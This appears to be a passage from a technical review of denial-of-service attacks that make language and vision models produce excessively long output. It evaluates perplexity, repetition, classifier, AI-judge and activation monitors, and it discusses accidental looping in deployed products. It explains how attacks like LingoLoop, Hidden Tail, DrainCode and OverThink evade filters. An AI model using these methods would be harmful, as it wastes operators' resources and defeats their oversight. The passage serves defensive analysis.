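A text filter has a fairer chance of catching an attack that is in the text. *Crabs*, by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), describes such an attack, AutoDoS, which uses fluent English requests and needs no access to the model's parameters. AutoDoS expands a question into a tree of related points that the answer has to cover. The answer becomes long because the request calls for a lot of material, and it need not repeat itself, since each point needs different content. Zhang and colleagues also discuss how to avoid repetition. AutoDoS is therefore a resource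 consumption attack but not a repetition attack, though it is still a useful test of whether fluent wording defeats a request filter.

It certainly defeats a filter that looks for high perplexity. AutoDoS requests scored between 3.1 and 3.6 in *Crabs*, while the highest scores among benign requests were between 26 and 30.5. These numbers look very different from those in other studies:

| Study | Ordinary requests | Attack requests |
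|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (LoopLLM) | Average 69 | Averages 42 and 125 |
| Gao and colleagues (RECITE) | Averages 201 and 202 | Averages 40.5 and 42.8 |
| *Crabs* (AutoDoS) | Maxima 26 to 30.5 | 3.1 to 3.6 |

Perplexity scores depend on the scoring model, the subject matter and the length of the text, so the studies' scores are not on the same scale. If they were, a filter set at the *Crabs* maximum would reject RECITE's harmlessly worded requests, as well as the average ordinary request in the other two studies. Saying that an attack has "low perplexity" therefore means little without the benign requests used for comparison.

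AutoDoS prompts may have low perplexity partly because they are long, since Huang and colleagues found that perplexity fell with length. But AutoDoS prompts have lower perplexity than even the longest ordinary texts in that study, and about the same perplexity as long code files. A two-sided filter with a lower limit of 4 would therefore probably also block many legitimate requests containing code.

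*Crabs* also includes a self-monitoring test, but the judge read the answers, so the test does not show whether a judge could have recognised the requests. *Crabs* and the RECITE paper have three author names in common, so a test of request filters by another group is particularly useful.

*SHIELD* (Sivaroopan, Thilakarathna and colleagues, 2026) compares a perplexity filter, a filter that asks a language model to judge the request, and its own system, using LLaMA 2 as the target model. All four attacks tested were text. GCG-DoS and RL-GOAL use meaningless strings, EOGen mixes such strings with meaningful text, and AutoDoS is fully fluent.

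| Attack | Perplexity filter (F1) | Language-model filter (F1) | SHIELD (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG-DoS | 96.07 | 96.86 | 99.85 |
| RL-GOAL | 99.19 | 93.71 | 99.60 |
| EOGen | 95.77 | 81.34 | 95.32 |
| AutoDoS | 36.51 | 87.57 | 100.00 |

The F1 score combines precision $P$, the share of flagged requests that really are attacks, with recall $R$, the share of attacks that the filter flags:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

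Because precision can't exceed 1, recall must be at least $F_1/(2-F_1)$. The perplexity filter therefore caught at least 22% of AutoDoS requests, and the language-model filter caught at least 78%. The perplexity filter's result is still very poor, because a filter that flagged every request would get an $F_1$ of about 67% on a test set where half the requests were attacks.

In these results, fluent wording defeats the perplexity filter, but a language model that reads the same words recognises most of the attacks, presumably because the enormous size of the task is visible in the request. Both the language-model filter and the judge in the RECITE tests follow *LLM Self Defense*, a 2023 method by Phute, Helbling and colleagues. The judge most likely failed on RECITE because the attack was in a picture it did not read.

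### How SHIELD learns from missed attacks

SHIELD checks each request in up to three stages. It first compares the request with a database of known attacks and flags close matches in meaning. It then searches for exact pieces of known attacks inside longer texts. If neither check finds a match, a language model judges the request using the nearest examples from the database.

When an attack gets through and the target model writes an unusually long answer, SHIELD tests parts of the request on an isolated copy of the model to find the part responsible. It adds that part to the database and, if the attack is of a new type, rewrites the judge's instructions. SHIELD thus uses the long answer to identify an attack request that looked normal when it arrived.

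The perplexity filter scored slightly higher than SHIELD on EOGen (95.77 against 95.32), although Sivaroopan and colleagues write that SHIELD consistently achieves the highest scores. SHIELD also starts with some attack samples in its database, so it may have scored perfectly on AutoDoS partly because those samples included similar requests.

The method would not transfer directly to RECITE. If a malicious photograph got through in the captioning app, SHIELD would search the text for the responsible part and find only the question that accompanies every upload. Adding that question to the database would block all customers. The operator would need a similar system for pictures, which is a different and untested defence.

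Delay is another obstacle. SHIELD's first two stages took 97 and 63 milliseconds per request, while its language-model stage took 1,600. If the times Gao and colleagues report are in seconds, LLaVA 7B wrote an ordinary caption in 1.75, so checking every request with a language model could take almost as long as answering it. The hardware differed, but the comparison shows why SHIELD tries to catch attacks before the last stage.

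False alarms could be an even bigger problem. Jain and colleagues' whole-prompt perplexity filter flagged 6% of ordinary instructions. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, a filter with that false-alarm rate that caught every attack would also flag about 600 harmless requests for each one. F1 scores depend on how common attacks are in the test set, so a set with a large share of attacks hides this problem.

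### Ordinary wording and unclear intent

An attacker may not need to disguise the request. In 2024, Gao, Pang and colleagues wrote 125 plain requests for long output, covering repetition, recursion, counting, long articles and source code. The models they tested wrote fewer than 2,000 tokens on average. The researchers suspected that the models stopped early because the example answers used in fine-tuning were short. If so, the protection was a side effect of training and could weaken as developers train models to write longer answers.

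In *NaturalSloth*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) started with requests written by people and used several AI agents to produce more. All the requests were in natural language and asked for impractical or meaningless tasks. They consistently caused excessive output in a wide range of open and proprietary models, and jailbreak techniques strengthened the effect. Chen and colleagues conclude that attackers often don't need the optimised strings used in earlier work, and that existing defences have significant limitations.

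Their finding especially undermines perplexity filters, because a clearly worded request for pointless work can be as predictable as any other sentence. A language model might still detect that the task is meaningless, but that judgement is different from spotting gibberish and would be harder to make fairly, because people also ask for strange things out of curiosity.

*BenchOverflow* (2026) deals with this overlap. It covers plain requests that draw excessive text from a model without a jailbreak or special tokens. These can come from students misusing a model for homework, people curious to see what it will do, or someone trying to increase a bill, and the wording may be identical in all three cases. A filter could reasonably limit the answer to any of them, but the text alone doesn't show whether the sender is an attacker.

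The person sending the request may also be unaware of the attack. In *OverThink* (2025), the attacker plants decoy problems in a web page or other material that an application retrieves. A reasoning model, which works through a problem in additional text before it answers, uses tokens on the decoys and then gives the user the expected answer. Reasoning tokens rose by up to 46 times on one set of questions, and by up to 2.7 times in initial tests with images. Unlike RECITE's pixel changes, the decoys were text that a filter could read, yet filtering, paraphrasing and guardrails against planted instructions were largely ineffective. The attack shows how a request can hide the cause of a long answer. However, it wastes computation through long reasoning rather than loops, so it does not show whether a loop would remain hidden once the model began to write it.

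## Tests of the answer: repetition filters, safety classifiers and AI judges

Once a loop has begun, any person or program that examines the answer can find evidence of it. The fullest set of tests at this stage is in *LingoLoop Attack* (ICLR 2026), in which Fu, Jiang and colleagues made vision-language models loop and tried six defences. They concluded that the attack operates in a blind spot of current systems, but several of their tests did not check whether the answer looked wrong.

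### How LingoLoop prolongs an answer

Like RECITE, LingoLoop changes a picture slightly and leaves the question alone, and the attacker needs the model's parameters to make the picture. The method makes the end-of-sequence token less likely, concentrating on the places where an answer would naturally stop. Fu and colleagues ran 10,000 ordinary pictures through each model and found that answers tend to end after punctuation and rarely after an adjective or adverb. They also found that the model's internal activations were smaller and varied less in looping answers than in normal ones, so the method encourages repetition by pushing activations to be smaller and less varied.

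The researchers tested four open models of about 3 to 8 billion parameters with a cap of 1,024 tokens. These are the average answer lengths for 200 everyday photographs, with the older verbose-image attack for comparison:

| Model | Ordinary picture | Verbose image | LingoLoop picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 86 | 332 | 1,002 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 67 | 395 | 1,020 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 89 | 346 | 798 |
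| InternVL3 8B | 76 | 362 | 554 |

Fu and colleagues describe the output as near-maximal on all four models. This is true of the first two, but InternVL3's answers averaged only 54% of the cap. They also give the energy for one InstructBLIP answer as 57.30 joules, but 57.30 is the response time in seconds. Energy use rose about sevenfold, from 429 to 3,152 joules.

The largest increase in answer length comes from a test with higher token caps. The researchers took pictures they had made for Qwen2.5-VL 3B under a cap of 2,048 tokens and ran them again with caps of 8K, 16K and 32K. Answers averaged 7,246, 13,163 and 23,845 tokens respectively, compared with 68 for ordinary pictures. On a second collection, answers at the 32K cap averaged 23,055 tokens, compared with 63 for ordinary pictures, a 367-fold increase.

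Some of these loops stopped on their own after thousands of tokens. Raising the cap from 16K to 32K allowed about 16,000 more tokens, but the average answer grew by only about 10,700, so on average about two-thirds of the answers were still running between the two caps.

The pictures also worked best with the exact question they were made for, which in Fu and colleagues' tests was "What is shown in this image?" When they reworded the question in four ways, answers averaged 550 to 611 tokens instead of 2,048. With unrelated questions, such as which ocean is the largest, the averages were 129 to 209 tokens, compared with 10 to 52 for ordinary pictures. The captioning app is an easy target in this respect because it asks the same question every time.

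In several of the published examples, the caption was wrong before it began to repeat. Qwen2.5-VL 3B described a box of cereal and a packet of coffee as a sandwich box, then listed slice after slice of bread with a bite taken out. The 7B version described a marina as a poster for a comics convention. A few chosen examples can't show how common such errors are, but they are evidence against the idea that each sentence in a loop is likely to be true of the picture. A program that compares captions with pictures, which Fu and colleagues did not test, might detect these errors even without checking for repetition.

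### Much weaker effects on larger and commercial models

Fu and colleagues also tested their pictures on a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL 32B, without using its parameters. Pictures made on the 7B version led to answers averaging 357 tokens, 1.8 times the average of 195 for ordinary pictures. Pictures made on InternVL3 led to answers averaging 288 tokens, 1.5 times the average of 191 for ordinary pictures.

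Some of this increase did not require an attack, because random noise of the same strength raised the average from 195 to 231 tokens. If unsuccessful pictures produced answers of at least normal length, an average of 357 tokens means that at most about a fifth of the answers reached the 1,024-token cap.

The researchers also sent 50 pictures to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two commercial models that are now well behind the frontier. They report that LingoLoop produced 22.7% more words than verbose images, an older attack, on GPT-4o and 30.6% more on Gemini. These figures don't show how much longer the answers were than answers to ordinary pictures. If verbose images had no effect on a 100-word caption from GPT-4o, for example, LingoLoop's caption would have about 123 words, which would hardly amount to denial of service.

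The monitoring tests below therefore tell us most about answers from small open models when the attacker has full access.

### Counting repeated phrases

The most direct test used an n-gram filter on 50 answers from a version of the attack that repeats long sentences. The filter flagged an answer if the same run of $n$ tokens occurred more than five times.

| Length of run ($n$) | Answers caught |
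|---|---|
| 3 | 68% |
| 4 | 56% |
| 5 | 48% |
| 6 | 48% |
| 7 | 36% |

Fu and colleagues conclude that no single run length $n$ gives a robust defence. But a run of seven tokens that occurs six times contains runs of three tokens that occur at least six times, so the filter with $n=3$ catches every answer that the filter with $n=7$ catches, and more. The only reason to choose a longer run would be to reduce false alarms, and the researchers did not test the filter on ordinary answers.

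A short run could cause many false alarms on code, tables or long articles, but a 40-token caption has little room for six copies of anything. The captioning app could probably use the most sensitive setting with almost no false alarms and catch around two-thirds of these answers. (With only 50 samples, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 54% to 79%.)

The filter missed a third of the answers even at $n=3$, which is surprising because an exact loop of a 30-token sentence completes its sixth copy after 180 tokens. The missed answers may have repeated passages of about 170 tokens or more, too long to fit six times in an answer of 1,024 tokens. The wording may also have kept changing, or some of the 50 answers may never have looped. Fu and colleagues do not describe the answers that got through.

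One of their examples does show how changing words can evade a filter that looks for longer repeated runs. The caption lists a truck, a car, a bus, a train and other vehicles, each described as yellow and black striped. Short runs such as "yellow and black" keep recurring, but a run of seven tokens usually includes the noun, which changes from item to item. Eventually the noun is always "plane" and the list becomes an exact loop, so a filter with $n=7$ would catch it later.

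Counting copies should therefore work better as a loop wastes more tokens. In an answer that ran to a 32K-token cap, even a repeated passage of 5,000 tokens would appear six times. The 32% miss rate may therefore overstate how often the filter would miss the most wasteful loops, as long as they repeat exactly. Fu and colleagues applied the filter to finished answers, but an operator would have to run it while the model is writing to save computing time.

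They also tested two settings that discourage repetition during generation. Stronger repetition penalties had no effect on Qwen2.5-VL 3B, whose attacked answers still averaged the 1,024-token cap. The other setting prevents the model from using any pair of tokens twice. Attacked answers again reached the cap, and ordinary captions grew from 68 to 207 tokens.

An answer in which no pair of tokens recurs is not a loop in the sense used here, so the result shows that LingoLoop can also keep a model writing without literal repetition. An operator who adopts this setting may therefore replace an obvious loop with long, varied text that an n-gram filter can't detect, while paying more for every ordinary caption.

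In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) are much more confident in simple filters. They write that repetition heuristics can easily flag highly repetitive output, which is one reason they designed an attack that avoids repetition. A catch rate of 36% to 68% is too low to count as "easily", but the filter that produced it was crude and not tuned for captions.

### Why harm classifiers let the loops through

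Fu and colleagues gave 50 attacked pictures, with the ordinary question and the resulting answers, to two versions of GuardReasoner-VL, a safety classifier for images and text. Both judged all 50 requests and answers harmless. Llama Guard 3 Vision, which sorts content into 13 categories such as violence and hate speech, also rated all 50 samples safe.

These verdicts were correct, because the looping captions contained nothing harmful and the classifiers had no category for wasted computing time.

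Fu and colleagues make nearly the same distinction when they write that current defences focus on content safety and overlook "resource safety". But they go too far in counting the classifier results as evidence of stealth. To measure how noticeable a loop is, they would have had to test whether a classifier could detect abnormally long or repetitive answers, and check its results on ordinary answers too.

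An operator who assumes that a commercial guardrail covers all kinds of attack would still be wrong if it only checks for harmful content. Better detection of violence would not help, but adding a separate check for excessive computation could be enough.

### Judges who already knew that something was wrong

In another test, Fu and colleagues used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge 50 looping answers. The task was narrower than ordinary output self-monitoring because the researchers told the judge that an anomaly had already been detected and that the answer was highly unusual and repetitive. The judge had to choose the most likely cause from four options: an internal glitch, an attack in the text, an attack in the image, or a cause that couldn't be determined from the evidence.

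Both judges chose the internal glitch for all 50 answers, and did so again when the researchers added the attacked picture. Fu and colleagues call this a "causal attribution gap" and say that the defence failed completely.

The judges noticed the loops, because the instructions had pointed them out, but they failed to name the cause. The design made the wrong choice, an internal glitch, attractive by giving "a decoding loop" as an example of one, which is exactly what the judges saw. The instructions also called the user's question simple and standard, which made an attack in the text seem less likely. Nothing comparable pointed to the image, whose changes were meant to be invisible.

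A reasonable analyst might also have chosen the glitch explanation, because a glitch is the best guess for any single loop if accidental loops are more common than attacks. A more careful judge would have said the cause was unclear, but neither model ever did.

The test also had no control set of ordinary faults, so it could not show whether the judges could tell attacks from faults under better conditions. A judge that always answers "glitch" gets every ordinary fault right and every attack wrong without distinguishing between them.

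Those conditions might include evidence from outside the single answer. An operator could check whether one account uploaded twenty pictures that all caused loops, or whether a slightly resized copy of the picture still caused one. The judges received no such evidence. The test is good evidence that two models from 2024 and 2025 couldn't identify an image attack from one case file, but it provides little evidence about whether an operator with normal records could.

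The operator can stop the waste without knowing what caused the loop. A program that detects a loop can end the answer whether an attacker or a bug started it. The cause matters when the operator has to decide whether to block an account, warn other customers or repair the model.

### A monitor inside the model and its false alarms

The last of the six defences was based on activations, which LingoLoop makes smaller. Fu and colleagues measured the average size of the activations over each answer and flagged answers that fell too far below the normal average. They used 50 ordinary pictures and attacked versions of the same pictures. The last column below adds a calculation for a service where one request in 10,000 is an attack.

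| Alarm threshold | Attacks caught | Ordinary answers flagged | False alarms per attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the normal average | 88% | 58% | 6,590 |
| 1 standard deviation below | 76% | 36% | 4,736 |
| 2 standard deviations below | 56% | 12% | 2,143 |
| 3 standard deviations below | 38% | 4% | 1,053 |

The calculation uses the share of attacks in all requests, $\pi$, the share of attacks caught, $T$, and the share of ordinary answers flagged, $F$:

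$$\text{false alarms per attack caught}=\frac{F(1-\pi)}{T\pi}.$$

In a million requests there would be 100 attacks. The strictest threshold would catch 38 of them and flag about 40,000 ordinary answers. Nobody could review so many by hand, and blocking them automatically would do more damage than most attacks. To get one false alarm per attack caught at the same detection rate, the monitor could flag only about one ordinary answer in 26,000. The reported 4% false-alarm rate comes from two of 50 ordinary pictures, a sample far too small to verify a rate of one in 26,000.

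There is also something wrong with the reported rates. Fu and colleagues appear to have calculated the normal average and standard deviation from the same 50 ordinary pictures that they used to count false alarms. Let $z$ be a picture's distance from that average in standard deviations, so that the mean of $z$ is 0 and the mean of $z^2$ is 1. The table puts 4% of ordinary pictures below −3, another 8% below −2 and another 24% below −1. These contribute at least

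$$0.04\times 9+0.08\times 4+0.24\times 1=0.92$$

to the mean of $z^2$. The 42% of pictures above the average have to balance the low values, which adds at least another $0.52^2/0.42\approx 0.64$. The total is then at least 1.56, although it must be 1.

So the rates are impossible if the baseline came from the same pictures. It may have come from other pictures that varied less, or the description or the numbers may contain a mistake. If it came from other pictures, the monitor would already have performed poorly on a new set of everyday photographs, and the more varied uploads of a real service could be harder still.

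False alarms would be less of a problem during a concentrated attack. If one request in 100 were malicious, the strictest threshold would raise about ten false alarms for each attack it caught. The operator could also run the monitor only on suspiciously long answers. If every attack but only one ordinary caption in 1,000 passed 300 tokens, the monitor would raise about 40 false alarms for its 38 correct ones in a million requests. This assumes that it wrongly flags the same share of long ordinary answers as of ordinary answers in general, though some of the long ones will be accidental loops.

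The response to an alarm also matters. Deleting 4% of all captions would be unacceptable, but limiting the flagged ones to 500 tokens would do little harm. The monitor that Fu and colleagues tested only compares a single average with a fixed threshold, so its poor results don't rule out that other detectors might use internal signals better, including those that researchers have trained specifically on loops.

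### Padding that a reader doesn't see

All of these tests dealt with loops that any reader would notice after a few lines. *Hidden Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack designed to be harder to notice. It uses altered pictures to make the model give a plausible answer and then repeat a special token, a marker that normally organises the text for the software. Most services remove such markers before they display an answer, so the user sees a normal reply after a long wait, although the model has generated a thousand or more extra tokens.

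The researchers tested three open models with a cap of 2,048 tokens. They used only ten pictures, each with 20 questions that they had not used to make the attack.

| Model | Normal answer (tokens) | Total under attack | Visible part under attack | Answers that reached the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 80 | 1,543 | 160 | 72% |
| MiMo-VL 7B | 324 | 1,831 | 468 | 84% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 212 | 1,495 | 298 | 68% |

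The visible part of the answers was longer than normal, but not absurdly so. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini score it from 1 to 5 for correctness, clarity and quality of writing. Under attack, the average score went from 4.72 to 4.75 on Qwen, from 4.67 to 4.29 on MiMo and from 4.09 to 3.68 on Gemma. Answers to verbose images, which leave the extra text visible, scored 4.08, 2.34 and 1.59 on the same three models. Hiding the extra text therefore made the answers read much better, except perhaps on Qwen, where answers scored fairly well even with the extra text visible.

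Zhang and colleagues did not test whether people notice the attack. They suggest that users will often blame the delay on the network. That is plausible for a single slow reply, but the response time on Qwen rose 18-fold, and they did not ask any users about the delay. They also did not ask anyone to look for the changes in the pictures. With the smallest changes they tried, no answer from Qwen or Gemma reached the cap. The changes in the main experiment were much larger, and the researchers judged from examples that these were still inconspicuous.

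The researchers didn't run a test from the operator's side either, where this attack should be especially easy to find because the operator's software receives every token before it removes the markers. No legitimate caption would contain a thousand copies of the same marker, so a rule that stops the answer after a few dozen would catch the attack with hardly any risk to ordinary answers. The operator could also block the model from writing those markers within an answer, although an attacker might then find a way to make it produce visible text instead. When the researchers left out the part of the method that asks for markers, 34% of answers still reached the cap, with visible parts averaging 830 tokens.

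An n-gram filter therefore has to check the output before the markers are removed. If the captioning company ran one on the captions in its database, it would find nothing. The company's bill might still reveal the problem, since a provider that charges for all generated tokens would count about 1,543 for a caption with only 160 visible tokens.

Pictures made for Qwen2.5-VL 7B did not push any answer to the cap on five other models, including the 3B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5-VL. This seriously limits the attack in practice, because the attacker would need to know which model a service uses and have a copy of it.

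### Code that works and keeps going

Padding can also be visible but look like part of the answer. In *DRAINCODE*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) attacked coding assistants that retrieve existing code and add it to the programmer's request. The attacker plants a short string in the stored code. When the assistant retrieves that code, the model writes the lines the programmer needs, then adds functions that serve no purpose. The method encourages varied output, so the attack consumes resources but usually doesn't cause repetition.

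With a cap of 1,024 tokens, answers from DeepSeek-Coder 7B on a set of function-completion tasks grew from 314 to 1,024 tokens on average. Response time rose from about 15 to 43 seconds. The share of tasks where the code passed its tests fell only from 33.1% to 31.9%, so automatic correctness tests would give almost no warning.

Wang and colleagues write that the attacked models kept 95% to 99% of their accuracy. This is true in most of their comparisons, but CodeQwen 7B dropped from 15.3% to 13.4% on a second set of tasks, keeping about 88% of its accuracy. Even this drop would be hard to notice in daily use, because the model failed most of those tasks before the attack.

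The researchers acknowledge that they tested three detection programs on the stored code rather than on the model's answers. A perplexity filter performed poorly. A classifier based on CodeBERT, a language model trained on code, did better. It would rank a poisoned sample as more suspicious than a clean one about 80% of the time, which is too weak for automatic blocking but could help select files for review. In the published examples, the planted string is a jumble of unrelated words in a comment, so a programmer who opened the right file would probably find it odd.

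Three experienced Python programmers rated 240 code samples without knowing which method had produced them. Readability barely changed, scoring 4.20 out of 5 for normal code and 4.19 or 4.17 for attacked code, depending on the set of tasks. Verbosity scores fell from 4.43 to 4.13 on one set and from 4.63 to 4.11 on the other. A high score probably meant concise code, so the drop suggests that the programmers noticed some of the padding. Wang and colleagues interpret the drop as a reduction in verbosity, but that makes little sense because the attacked code was several times as long.

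The programmers noticed verbosity about equally in code from two other attacks, which scored from 4.10 to 4.17. By this measure, DrainCode was no harder to notice than the other two. The programmers also rated style and did not say whether they suspected an attack. A user who had asked for two lines and received a page of unrelated functions might well have been more critical than these raters.

An n-gram filter would probably work poorly here, because the padding varies and legitimate code repeats itself. Attacks on reasoning models are similarly hard to detect. In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu and colleagues produced reasoning that averaged 19,263 tokens and resembled work on a hard problem. It passed their output checks 98.7% of the time. *Chatter Attack* (2026) reports that neither loop detection nor monitoring for excessive reasoning was effective against its very long reasoning. It also reports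 that even when the service banned an account, the resource-intensive requests had already run.

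## Observations of ordinary use: loops with no attacker

Both AI judges in the LingoLoop test attributed every loop to an internal glitch. That guess is more plausible if models often loop when nobody is attacking them. Company statements and developers' forums describe many accidental loops, but they rarely give a rate.

### Looping bugs in deployed products

According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173*, users reported between June and early August 2025 that Google's Gemini kept insulting itself while attempting tasks. Windows Central's *Google’s Gemini AI had a full-on meltdown while coding* describes a user who left Gemini building a compiler in the code editor Cursor and came back to pages of self-criticism. The article cites a count of up to 86 repetitions of "I am a disgrace". Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug* quotes Logan Kilpatrick, a Google product lead, calling the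 problem an "annoying infinite looping bug".

Google DeepMind said that the bug affected "less than 1 percent of Gemini traffic". Operators of large services rarely publish such figures, but this one is only an upper limit. If traffic means requests, the true rate could be anywhere from a few per million to nearly 10,000 per million.

Other Gemini loops attracted less attention. *Gemini 2.5 Model Bug Causing Massive Bills*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes how Gemini 2.5 Flash repeatedly wrote the code for a line break until it reached its cap of 65,536 tokens. The customer who posted it started looking for a cause only after the monthly bill soared. In *Gemini-2.5-flash repeats tokens until max-tokens reached in structured output*, another developer estimated that about 30% of answers to one type of request, which asked for a fixed data format, ran to the cap, usually repeating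 a few sentences. This is one person's estimate for one type of request, and developers whose requests work have little reason to post.

angusma describes the case closest to the captioning app in *Gemini 2.5 Flash generates repetitive text*. The request contained an image, a text file and instructions, and the answer repeated itself until it reached the cap. When angusma sent the same request again, it worked normally.

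Newer Gemini versions have had similar problems. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* warns that a temperature below the default of 1.0 may cause looping, particularly on complex mathematical or reasoning tasks. Nokiapoweruser, a technology site, reports a fix for looping text in Gemini 3.5 Flash but does not say how often the looping occurred.

Some apparent loops start outside the model. In *Infinity request loop*, a user of Google's coding app Antigravity complains that the app kept resending the same request and used up all their credits. This happened with both Gemini and Claude, which suggests the app was at fault. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) studies a model that writes text byte by byte. The software that displayed the model's answers live sometimes showed Chinese characters twice, but the same answers did not have the repeats when they were delivered all at once.

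### Loops on hard problems

Researchers can measure loop rates more reliably than forum users because they choose the requests and keep every answer. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, built LoopBench, a set of 700 tasks of the kinds they had seen cause loops, such as long division, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and logical paradoxes. For comparison, they also used AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, and part of SuperGPQA, another difficult question set. These are the loop rates for some of the models:

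| Model | LoopBench | AIME 2025 | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 62.0% | 6.7% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.7% | 0% | 1.0% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 22.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (thinking) | 5.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 4.7% | 0% | 0% |

The LoopBench rates are high partly because the researchers chose tasks that provoke loops. Nearly all the loops from Gemini and Claude were repeated digits. Repeated statements, which are closer to the fluent loops in the covertness claim, occurred in only about 0.3% of tasks. However, finding no loops in 30 problems is weak evidence about how often a large service loops. To rule out a rate of 20 loops per million with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 150,000 requests without a loop.

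Settings and definitions also change the looping rate. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counted an answer as looping if the same run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. At a temperature of zero, the 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen looped on 37% of AIME answers, compared with 6.7% in Duan and colleagues' test at a different setting. *One Byte, One Token* used a much looser measure, any repeated run of eight units, and found repetition in 46% of answers from one model and in 13% and 6% from two others on the same prompts.

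Pipis and colleagues found that larger models looped less. Duan and colleagues found no significant correlation between size and looping, but in their results for the DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen family, the looping rate fell from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 50% at 32 billion.

Harder problems caused more loops in most of the models that Pipis and colleagues tested. OpenThinker3 1.5B, for example, looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest. They explain this with a simple model of learning. Suppose the training examples take the correct next step with probability $1-p$ and go back to an earlier point with probability $p$. If the model can't tell the correct step from the others in a group of $n$, it gives each of them a probability of

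$$\frac{1-p}{n}.$$

With $p=0.3$ and $n=5$, each candidate has a 14% probability and going back has a 30% probability. Greedy decoding therefore goes back every time, even though the training examples usually moved forward.

This suggests that accidental loops should be rarer on easy tasks, such as captioning an ordinary photograph, and that a loop there is more suspicious. But both studies used text problems, so the rate for captions is unknown.

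### Work that nobody reads

*Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (Wang, Zou and Min, 2025) describes a system that explained the code of financial transaction software in large batches. The answers looped to the output cap. This slowed 75% to 80% of test runs, and processing took 40 to 160 minutes instead of 28. The paper gives 28 minutes both as the normal time for one transaction and as the baseline for a batch of 20, so it's unclear how much work these times cover. The team noticed the delays first and found the loops when they examined the logs.

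Fluent loops occur in ordinary use, so they are not a sign of an attacker. In one answer, the model listed rules for lifting restrictions on bank accounts. Rules 17 to 22 repeated rules 11 to 16, and the list continued in this way. Each rule was fluent and looked relevant, so someone who read only a few lines could easily have missed the repetition.

Loops are even easier to overlook in hidden reasoning, which customers pay for but don't see (*Temperature vs thinking level for LLM products*, 2026). *Gemini 3 Flash Preview Bug* (2026) describes a request in which 15,356 of 16,233 tokens were hidden reasoning, with the model checking one number after another without reaching an answer. *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, a forum post on the same bug, reports that the service then delivered the unfinished reasoning as if it were the answer. Users could read the loop only because of this second fault.

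Agents, models that carry out tasks by calling other software, can repeat whole actions. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a customer reports that the model sometimes called the same tool for hours, in some cases 37. One day's 83 requests cost more than £400, or about £4.80 each. Another developer in the thread reported repeated calls in almost 70% of interactions with Gemini 2.5 Flash, even when the tool returned an error message forbidding them. An output cap may not stop this repetition, because it applies to each answer separately and a tool call can be very short.

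### Repetition that people want

Loop detectors in deployed products have cut off useful answers. A Cursor user asked for the internet address 2001:db8::1 in binary, which contains more than 80 zeros in a row. The user reports in *[Bug] False positive in Agent Looping detection* that Cursor's loop detector ended the answer partway through the zeros. Cursor agreed that this looked like a false positive. The user got the full answer by asking for the address in a code block, so the detector's decision depended on formatting as well as content.

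In a reply to *Connectivity issues abruptly break running streams of changes*, Cursor also says that its detector can trigger incorrectly during long tasks with many changes. In January 2026, SandyTao520 (2026) proposed a setting to turn off loop detection in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding assistant, because it sometimes flagged productive repetition. None of these sources gives a false-alarm rate.

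Loops are particularly hard to detect in code. *Rethinking Repetition Problems of LLMs in Code Generation* (2025) examines answers that repeat a structure while the content changes, such as a long series of "else if" branches with different conditions. A correct program can contain this pattern, but a model can also get stuck in it, because each branch makes another more likely. A filter would have to determine whether the program needs the next branch, which is much harder than counting copies.

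### The odds that a loop is an attack

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 20 out of every million requests to the captioning app loop by accident and one loops because of an attack. With $g$ for the rate of accidental loops and $a$ for the rate of attack loops, the chance that a given loop is an attack is

$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{loop})=\frac{a}{a+g}=\frac{1}{1+20}\approx 4.8\%.$$

An investigator who knew only that an answer had looped would be right to guess a glitch about 95% of the time. The result depends heavily on the accidental rate, as these examples show if the attack rate stays at one per million:

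| Accidental loops per million requests | Share of loops that are attacks |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% |
| 20 | 4.8% |
| 10,000 (the 1% limit that Google gave for its 2025 bug) | 0.01% |
| 300,000 (the developer's 30% estimate for one request type) | 0.0003% |

An operator needs to know how often loops occur without an attacker on their own service, preferably for each type of request. Old logs can provide an estimate, although they may include attacks that nobody identified.

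### What would change the odds

Additional evidence $E$ changes the odds according to

$$\frac{P(\text{attack}\mid E)}{P(\text{accident}\mid E)}=\frac{a}{g}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{attack})}{P(E\mid\text{accident})}.$$

In the example, the odds of an attack rather than an accident start at 1 to 20. Evidence would have to be 20 times as likely in an attack as in an accident to make the two explanations equally probable. That ratio would have to be 380 for an attack to be 95% probable.

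The same picture causing loops in several unrelated accounts could be evidence that strong. If, again for illustration, this happened with half of the attack pictures but only one in 1,000 of the pictures that loop by accident, the odds would become 25 to 1 in favour of an attack. The operator would still have to rule out that the accounts shared the picture because it was popular or came from a tutorial. If a clean copy exists online, the operator could test whether it also causes a loop. A loop that occurs only with a slightly altered version would be much more suspicious.

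Repeating a request is a limited test of whether a loop was accidental, because an accidental loop can come back every time under some settings. Angusma's request worked on the second attempt, and the customer with the £400 bill found that the same prompt ran normally a few minutes later. But another user, in *Gemini 2.5-flash stuck in a tool call loop*, describes "rare (but deterministic)" loops with settings meant to make the software choose the same tokens each time.

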